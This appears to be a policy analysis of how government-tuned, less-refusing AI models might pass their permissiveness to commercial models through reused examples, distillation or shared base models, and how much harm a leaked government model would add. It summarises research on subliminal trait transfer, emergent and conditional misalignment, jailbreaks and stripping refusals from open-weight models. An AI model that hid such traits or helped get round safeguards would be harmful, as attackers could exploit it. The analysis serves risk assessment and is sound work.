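Government tuning could reach commercial models most directly through reused training examples, such as a file of munitions questions and answers that an employee wrote for a government model. A classified network keeps soldiers' prompts from leaving, but it doesn't restrict examples that someone writes in an ordinary office after hearing which questions the model keeps refusing.

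Contract terms could block some of this. The General Services Administration's March 2026 draft clause on AI systems barred suppliers from using government data to train or improve a model for any other customer or any commercial purpose, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The contracting news service PubKGroup reports that the June revision kept a ban on using the data for model training. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) point out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the revision would also bind companies further down the supply chain that have no direct contract with the government.

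The clause would leave gaps even if it were finalized. It would not automatically apply to contracts that the Pentagon negotiates itself. The government would own custom work done for it, probably including the munitions file, but would struggle to claim a new set that the same employee wrote from memory for a commercial model.

A developer can also use a military test to choose between candidate versions of its commercial model. FitzGerald and colleagues count a refusal as a failure on the veterans' questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which presents a second military test, also counts refusals as failures, measuring how often a model declines to pick an answer to a valid question about military doctrine. A developer that relies on such a test may choose the version that refuses less, even if it hasn't trained any version on military text.

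A small weight is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that candidate A scores 90 on all the developer's ordinary tests and answers 50 per cent of the military questions, while candidate B scores 89 and answers 80 per cent. If the military test counts for 5 per cent of the total, the results are:

A: 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88.0

B: 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 80 = 88.6

B wins even though it is worse at everything the commercial customers wanted. A second test that penalises answers to harmful requests would guard against this, as would a rule that military scores count only for the government version.

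Keeping the test questions classified is a weaker barrier than it looks, because a developer can write substitutes. FitzGerald and colleagues had a model generate questions from a list of 62 military subjects without showing it the veterans' questions. Models' answer and refusal rates on the generated questions still had correlations of at least 0.6 with their rates on the veterans' questions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

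### Starting from the same model

Developers usually make several products from one trained model. If they loosen that model for government use before splitting it into government and public versions, the public version could inherit the changes. Training one version after the split doesn't affect the other.

A developer could find it cheaper to train a shared model with few refusals and add them afterwards for the public, because refusals are hard to remove once a model has learned them. EdgeRunner's military training, for example, left nearly all of gpt-oss-20b's refusals in place. The general arrangement is realistic, since Anthropic already sells one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos, with stronger safeguards on Fable. The public would notice little while the added safeguards worked, but anyone who got past them would find a more compliant model.

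Contracts and classified networks don't block this channel, because no government material has to move. The developer would instead have to test the shared model with its filters switched off and decide how much the model should refuse without them.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Developers often make a smaller commercial model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. Research on subliminal learning suggests that if the larger model were a permissive government version, the smaller one might become permissive too, even if the developer left out the larger model's answers about weapons.

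Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it produce unrelated material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that hinted at the trait and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often picked up the trait anyway if both had started from the same model. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait did not pick it up.

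*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the main result with 10,000 filtered examples per student. In the most striking case, Donald Trump appeared in about 78 per cent of a student's answers about politicians when its teacher had favoured Trump, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a control student. But a model from Mistral showed almost no effect, and some animals became less common in the answers of students whose teachers favoured those animals.

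Two later experiments gave conflicting evidence about how much the effect would matter to a developer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they changed the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. One student model named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers when given the instructions used in its training, and in 13 per cent when given no instructions.

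Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they trained all the weights, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. They also found that teacher and student don't strictly need a common origin. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both initial weights and the order of training data. The effect should therefore be strongest inside a single company, where models share an origin.

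Preferences for animals are a long way from refusals, but König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured refusals directly. They suppressed the refusals of two open-weight models, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, by varying amounts and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless questions. They trained students of the same model on those harmless answers alone, then put 100 harmful requests to teachers and students. The percentages that got a harmful answer were:

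| Suppression of the teacher's refusals | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Mild | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Moderate | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| Strong | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Strongest | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

König and colleagues summarise each result as a transfer ratio, which is the student's rise divided by the teacher's. For the most heavily altered Qwen teacher it is

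(60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61,

so the student took on about three-fifths of the teacher's extra compliance from answers that contained nothing harmful. The ratio for Llama was 0.32, though 19 per cent of that teacher's responses were garbled, which may have affected the result.

These are the most relevant figures available, and they are worrying for a developer that distils from a model that never refuses. A government model loosened only on munitions and secret documents might still refuse most ordinary harmful requests. That would put it closer to the mild row, where the Llama student didn't change and the Qwen student went from 6 to 12. Both students had only 7 billion parameters, and König and colleagues used a form of LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' objection could apply too.

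Starting the student from another company's model may not remove the risk either. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one version of a Qwen model to accept a risk of harming people when this served its work goals, and another version to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions correctly, and students built on IBM's Granite model learned from those answers. When the students later had to choose between a business goal and human safety, the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose safety 28 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the other. The students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern, but the teachers' own refusals had barely changed, so the students had little change to learn from them.

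Tang and Yen also found a partial remedy. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 per cent of the positions in their answers. Ignoring those positions in training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 points to 10 without a significant loss of skill. A developer with both a permissive and an ordinary version of a model could make the same comparison.

Behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may pass less easily from one model to another. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teacher models that refused whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' word probabilities inherited more. A government model that loosened only when its instructions identified a military user might therefore be a safer teacher than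 one that was permissive with everybody. However, in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits that reached a first student faded only slowly in later generations of models.

Government tuning could reach a commercial model if the developer distils that model from the government version. Running the government version on classified networks wouldn't prevent this, because the developer presumably keeps its own copy outside them. The simplest way to prevent it is to distil from the ordinary version, which the developer also has.

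### Whether loosening spreads to other subjects

If a few military examples did get into a commercial model's training, they might change more than its answers about munitions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this didn't happen with secure code, or with insecure code presented as teaching material.

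OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. In Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues' *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. A 2026 replication, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on insecure code reduced alignment in all four model families it covered. One of the models had 397 billion parameters, so the effect is not confined to small models.

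Training a model to refuse less only partly resembles these experiments, where the answers were wrong or harmful to the person who asked. The teaching-material result suggests that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, and a correct answer to a soldier's question about munitions shows no intent to mislead or harm the soldier. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, only in a few areas, and showed no general malice. However, about half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to people who had asked about an everyday problem, an unintended effect of the training.

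A closer match is an experiment by Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, who trained models to stop refusing in one subject and then checked the others. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the refusal rates in per cent were:

| Subject of the requests | Original model | After loosening on cybersecurity | After loosening on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
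| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |

"Safety" here is a broad category of harmful requests. Loosening the model on cybersecurity with only 620 examples removed about a third of its safety refusals but had little effect on the other subjects. Loosening it on safety weakened refusals on every subject in the table. A Qwen model showed a similar contrast. If larger models behave the same way, reusing examples from a government cyber model would do limited damage elsewhere, while reusing broad examples about violence and weapons could do a great deal of damage.

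Mushtaq and colleagues also found that the spread is largely preventable. When they added examples of proper refusals in the other subjects, Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity recovered fully, but its refusals on bias recovered only to 56.5 per cent. When they used ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of examples added, both were restored. Commercial developers already train on many such refusals, which should dilute the effect of a batch of military examples included by accident.

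Later training can also hide a problem. Wang and colleagues suppressed the effects of training on insecure code with just 200 good examples, as measured by standard questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a similarly damaged GPT-4o, after training on 10,000 good examples, gave only 0.1 per cent misaligned answers on standard tests. It still occasionally gave bad answers when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. By analogy, a commercial model that had inherited some military permissiveness might show it only when a prompt reads like a soldier's.

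### What staff bring back

An engineer who has spent a year treating every refusal to a soldier as a fault may return to the commercial team believing that models should refuse less. OpenAI's embedded engineers are the most obvious candidates, but the tabletop exercises also involve the companies' policy experts, who may help decide what the public versions refuse. A company could then give more lenient instructions to the people who grade the model's answers, or tolerate more borderline answers.

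Secrecy rules stop an engineer from repeating what was in a briefing but not from learning from it. Written standards for the commercial model would help more, especially if changes needed approval from people who had not worked on the government version. No experiment has measured how government work affects engineers' later decisions about commercial models. It could also make them more cautious, for example if they had watched a model give confident, wrong advice about targets.

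### Needless refusals

If commercial models start to refuse less, the reason may be unrelated to the military. Customers dislike models that refuse harmless questions, and a developer that ignores their complaints loses business. Such refusals are common. Before any loosening, Mushtaq and colleagues' Mistral model refused 42 per cent of a set of harmless requests meant to catch excessive caution, and their Qwen model refused 51.5 per cent. In *ARMOR 2025*, two other models seemed to refuse because of particular words, such as "engage", regardless of the question's subject. A developer that fixed this problem for civilian customers would also produce a model that refused soldiers less.

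FitzGerald and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because they tested models from before and after the July 2025 contracts on the same questions. The percentages refused were:

| Developer | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT 4.1 | 87.3 | GPT 5.2 | 95.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9 | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini | 49.8 | Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 83.3 |

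OpenAI's and xAI's later models refused more, and Google's change of about two points could be due to chance. The xAI comparison depends on the setting, since Grok 4.1 Fast refused only 41.6 per cent with its reasoning switched off. These results are evidence against any large spread by the end of 2025, but the later models came out within about six months of the contracts, perhaps too soon for government tuning to have affected them. The results are weak evidence about 2026, when the Pentagon began to demand "all lawful uses" from every supplier and the companies moved onto classified networks.

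To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare subjects as well as dates. Customers complain about medicine, fiction, law and computer security, but few of them ask how to place a demolition charge. If developers were only responding to customers, refusals should fall most on the subjects customers care about. The part of a decline that might come from government work is roughly

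(fall in refusals on military questions) − (fall in refusals on harmless civilian questions).

If the first fell from 60 to 35 per cent and the second from 40 to 20, the first would have fallen by 5 points more. A test of 221 questions is too small to detect that difference reliably, since chance could easily move the first figure by as much. A test of a few thousand questions would be more reliable. Even then, the larger fall might have occurred because the developer improved how its model handles violence in general, for novelists as much as for soldiers.

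Comparing companies would help show whether government work makes commercial models refuse less. Anthropic lost most of its Pentagon work in 2026, while OpenAI, Google and xAI expanded theirs. If refusals on munitions fell at those three but not at Anthropic, while refusals on civilian subjects fell at all four, government work would be a more likely cause. The companies also differ in their general attitude to refusals, so the comparison would need figures from before these changes.

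Until someone makes such measurements, customer pressure is the better explanation for most of any decline in refusals. It affects every developer all the time, even when teams don't share files or habits. Training records could settle the question for a particular model by showing whether its developer used examples or tests written for a government customer. The developer could then train one small copy of the model with that material and one without it, and compare how often each refuses.

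## How much harm a leaked government model would add

The harm from leaking a permissive government model depends on what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do already, so a leak could do little harm. For example, if a criminal used a stolen model to plan a break-in that a free model would have planned just as well, the leak would leave the victim no worse off.

### Marginal harm

Marginal harm is the harm a leaked model makes possible beyond what the best alternatives already allow. The idea comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that anyone who warns about such a model should compare it with closed models or with older technology such as web search. For a leak, the comparison is

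marginal harm = H(leaked model) − H(best alternative)

where H is the harm a particular attacker would probably cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang attacking 100 hospitals would break into 10 without AI, 30 with the best free model and 34 with the leaked one. The leaked model looks responsible for 24 break-ins if the comparison is with no AI at all, but its marginal harm is four.

Attackers differ in the best alternative they have to a leaked model. A teenager may have only a public chatbot, while a gang can rent servers and run an open-weight model. A large state has expert hackers and probably its own models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that human researchers can already find many of the software flaws that the most advanced models find.

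Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of a model's added risk into six steps. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, works out how much risk already exists, identifies existing defenses, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

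The marginal harm of a leaked government model falls when the alternatives available to the public become more dangerous. If training examples written for soldiers made commercial models more willing to explain explosives, a leaked government model would add less harm, but only because the public could already get the same answers. A low figure therefore doesn't mean that the world is safe. The measure works best for leaks of weights and access. It is of little use for contract terms, because an attacker gains nothing when a second agency gets the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause.

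### Jailbreaking a public model

An attacker who wants a capable model without its refusals can try to jailbreak a public one. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But jailbreaking is getting harder. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

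A jailbreak that takes several hours of expert work is beyond most teenagers, but a gang or an intelligence service could easily manage it. The time required may also fall. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Some companies protect their models much better than others. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that protection varies between companies.

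Some requests don't need a jailbreak, as the Law Reform Institute found when it asked public models about controlled weapons. Others need a jailbreak that works every time, and unreliability is the greatest weakness of a jailbroken public model. The developer can read the requests, close the account and fix the jailbreak, perhaps in the middle of the attacker's operation. The developer and the government noticed the jailbreak behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic within days of the model's release.

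### Open-weight models with their refusals removed

No developer monitors how people use an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals without altering the model.

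FitzGerald and colleagues likewise got a free Google model to answer nearly all the soldiers' questions by suppressing its refusals. Attackers don't need to do this themselves, because hobbyists publish altered models, as they did after the LLaMA leak.

Price is no obstacle either. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the least capable of the four. Lower capability is the usual drawback of open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by some months.

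Developers also sell permissive models to vetted civilians. In June 2026 OpenAI made one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable, and Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. An attacker who can pass for a security company, or bribe someone at a real one, may not need the Pentagon's version.

### Why it matters whether weights or access leaked

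A model is useful to an attacker only if it can do a task and is willing to. Call the share of the attacker's tasks that the model could do c, and the share of those that it will actually do w. Its usefulness is then c × w. The figures below are invented, but they show how the two kinds of leak differ:

| What the attacker has | c | w | c × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, jailbroken when possible | 80% | 50% | 40% |
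| Open-weight model, refusals removed | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Access to a permissive government model | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Stolen weights of the public version, refusals removed | 78% | 95% | 74% |
| Stolen weights of the government version, refusals removed | 80% | 95% | 76% |

The best alternative to a leaked model here is the open-weight model, at 57 per cent. Stealing the government version's weights raises that figure by 19 percentage points, while stealing the public version's weights raises it by 17. The government version's permissiveness accounts for only two of the 19 points, because a thief with the weights can train the refusals out of either version. The other 17 come from the stolen model being more capable than any free one.

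The two-point difference allows for some damage from removing the refusals. EdgeRunner's military model lost little skill when FitzGerald and colleagues suppressed most of its refusals, and someone who can smuggle a terabyte out of a guarded network can presumably suppress refusals too. The model lost noticeably more skill when they pushed it to answer almost every question, so a thief who wanted a model that compliant would have some reason to prefer one its developer had trained to be permissive from the start.

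When only access leaks, by contrast, the model's permissiveness can account for all the added harm, because an outsider with a borrowed login can't retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. Access to the permissive version gives the outsider 15 points more than the open-weight model. A login for an ordinary version on the same network, with the same refusals as the public one, would add nothing, since its 40 per cent is less than the 57 per cent available for free.

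How much harm a leaked government model would add depends on what the developer loosened. A model changed only to read documents marked SECRET is no more willing to write an exploit than the public version. Unintended users also usually lose access once the host notices and closes the account.

The table also leaves out defence knowledge. If an agency has fine-tuned a model on classified manuals, anyone who steals the weights can question it about those manuals. Open-weight models won't gain this knowledge just by becoming more capable. As with a leak of documents, the harm lasts until the weapons or procedures change, which may take decades. For a government model with ordinary abilities and secret training material, this could easily be the most serious part of the harm.

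### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model's lead in capability shrinks as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models trail the best public closed models by L months, and the stolen model matches what was the best public model a months ago, then its lead lasts about

L − a months.

Estimates of L depend on what the researchers measured:

| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
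| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall figure. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had first reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other leading open-weight models have been between 71 and 175 days behind at release.

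Taking L as three months, a stolen model that was one month old would keep its general lead for

3 − 1 = 2 months.

The gap is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates it at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. If L is 6.5 months, the same stolen model would stay ahead for five and a half months.

Government models are often older than that by the time anyone can steal them. If security approval for a classified network took three months, a model would have no general lead left on the day it went into service, though it would still have a lead of about three and a half months in hacking. The time a thief spends copying the file also shortens the lead. A model that the government received before the public did would have a longer lead. If it arrived two months early, a would be −2 and the general lead would last five months.

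L also depends on the attacker's equipment. Someone with only a gaming computer can't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for home hardware match the frontier within a year. But someone with home hardware couldn't run a stolen frontier model either, so this longer gap matters mainly for small government models made for laptops and vehicles.

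A lead of a few months can be worth very little or a great deal. Epoch AI compares its average gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure that is easier to interpret, namely that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can. It also reports that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and the two figures agree:

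2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

By the same formula, a two-month lead would let the thief attempt tasks only about 29 per cent longer.

The difference can be much larger on a long attack. NIST, the US standards agency, published results from a simulated network break-in of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, got about halfway, reaching step 17 on average. The most capable American models reached 28.5, so a thief using one of them could come close to taking over the network.

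Benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it is. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Barry still put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind on a cyber index. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives another example, in which the evaluation group METR rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025 as about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was then nearly nine months old.

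### OpenAI's worst-case tests

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it simulated something close to a leak. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers took the role of an attacker who already had the weights. They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking, and gave the biology version a web browser.

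Both versions did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already on sale, which the company rated below its "High" level of danger in the two fields. The retrained model was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests some other open-weight model already scored about as well. This assessment of marginal harm considered a named threat and compared the model with named alternatives, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

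The result can't be applied to a leaked government model, because OpenAI had chosen to release a model weaker than its best, but a developer could use the same method. Before handing over its government model, it could retrain the model in the same way, compare it with the best open-weight model of the day and tell the Pentagon how much harm a theft would add. No developer has said that it has done this.

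### A laboratory trial

Tests on a computer don't show whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory, alone and without instruction, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

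Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent), but the difference could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

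The models in the trial ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the AI group had something like access to a permissive version. The trial compared this group with people who had no AI at all. The benefit of a permissive model over an ordinary public one should be even smaller than the benefit measured in the trial, unless people do worse with the ordinary model than with no AI.

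This result is reassuring mainly about novices using mid-2025 models. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year out of date. The people governments worry about most are trained biologists with a gap in their knowledge, who would know when a model had given them a wrong sequence. Since no developer is known to have loosened a government model on biological weapons, this part of the added harm would for now have to come from stolen weights.

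### Cyberattacks

The evidence that AI helps attackers is much stronger for hacking. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had automated the search for software flaws with an open-weight model, and they judged the marginal risk low. That judgement is now out of date. Models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024, and less than two years later AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the figure at 50 per cent.

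Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser some time before they reach users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, a free model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Anyone who opened a web page carrying one of these attacks could have lost passwords and files. Real attackers are also using such tools. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

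These results make AI-assisted hacking look more dangerous and a leaked model look less so, since they come from models that anyone can download. What a leak would add is the attacks that only the newest models can manage, for as long as that remains true. Anthropic released its restricted model Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model now matches it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Moonshot released those weights on November 4, so a thief who had stolen Mythos 5 on its first day would have been ahead by

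148 days, or a little under five months.

The Discord group that got into the earlier Mythos model in April had a similar advantage. According to Fasano and colleagues, it took about five months for an open-weight model with comparable skills to appear. The group could have done real damage in that time if it had wanted to and had kept its access.

Some people think even the newest models add less than their developers suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold more widely, did as well as the first Mythos on a range of cyber tests. If the sceptics are right, a leak of Mythos would have added little even in April, because the best alternative was already on sale and an expert could probably have got past its safeguards. AISI's simulated networks also lack security staff trying to remove an intruder, so they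 may exaggerate what any of these models would achieve against a well-run company.

The timing of a leak matters as much as the size of the model's lead, because defenders use the same months to find and fix flaws. Defenders with early access to the first Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the model in the first week could have attacked flaws that nobody had yet repaired. By the fifth month, defenders would have fixed many of them. A leak therefore does most of its harm in its early weeks, when people are also least likely to have noticed it.

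Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The critic's argument is stronger than Delangue's in the case of hospitals, which often run old software they can't easily update.

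### What would change the answer

The argument that a leak would add little harm assumes that attackers have good alternatives, and these could get worse. Better safeguards on public models would not be enough by themselves to make a leak add more. In the invented example, if jailbreaks worked 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, the public model's usefulness would fall from 40 to 4 per cent, but the attacker could turn to the open-weight model, whose usefulness is 57 per cent. The permissive government model would still add 15 points.

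A wider gap to open-weight models would matter more. If they could do only 30 per cent of the tasks, their usefulness would fall to 28.5 per cent, and a jailbroken public model would become the best alternative. Access to the government model would then add 32 points. Better safeguards on public models would now make a difference, raising that figure to 43.5 points. The lead would also last longer: a stolen model that is two months old stays ahead on hacking for 4.5 months if L is 6.5, and for 10 months if L is 12.

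The gap has not widened so far. AISI measured a gap in hacking skill of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and says it has broadly held since. But Chinese developers have begun to worry about what they release. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model before releasing its weights. AISI's results suggest that the model still had plenty of hacking skill, though a more thorough effort might leave a model with much less.

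Leaving dangerous material out of training would also undermine the claim that permissiveness hardly matters once the weights have leaked, because that claim assumes the public model can already do what it refuses to do. If a developer removed the knowledge from its public models and kept it in the government version, a thief couldn't restore it to a public model by training away refusals. The thief would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which might be beyond a gang and would certainly take longer. The government version would then be much more valuable to steal than the public one, and the difference would grow as developers got better at making their public models safe.
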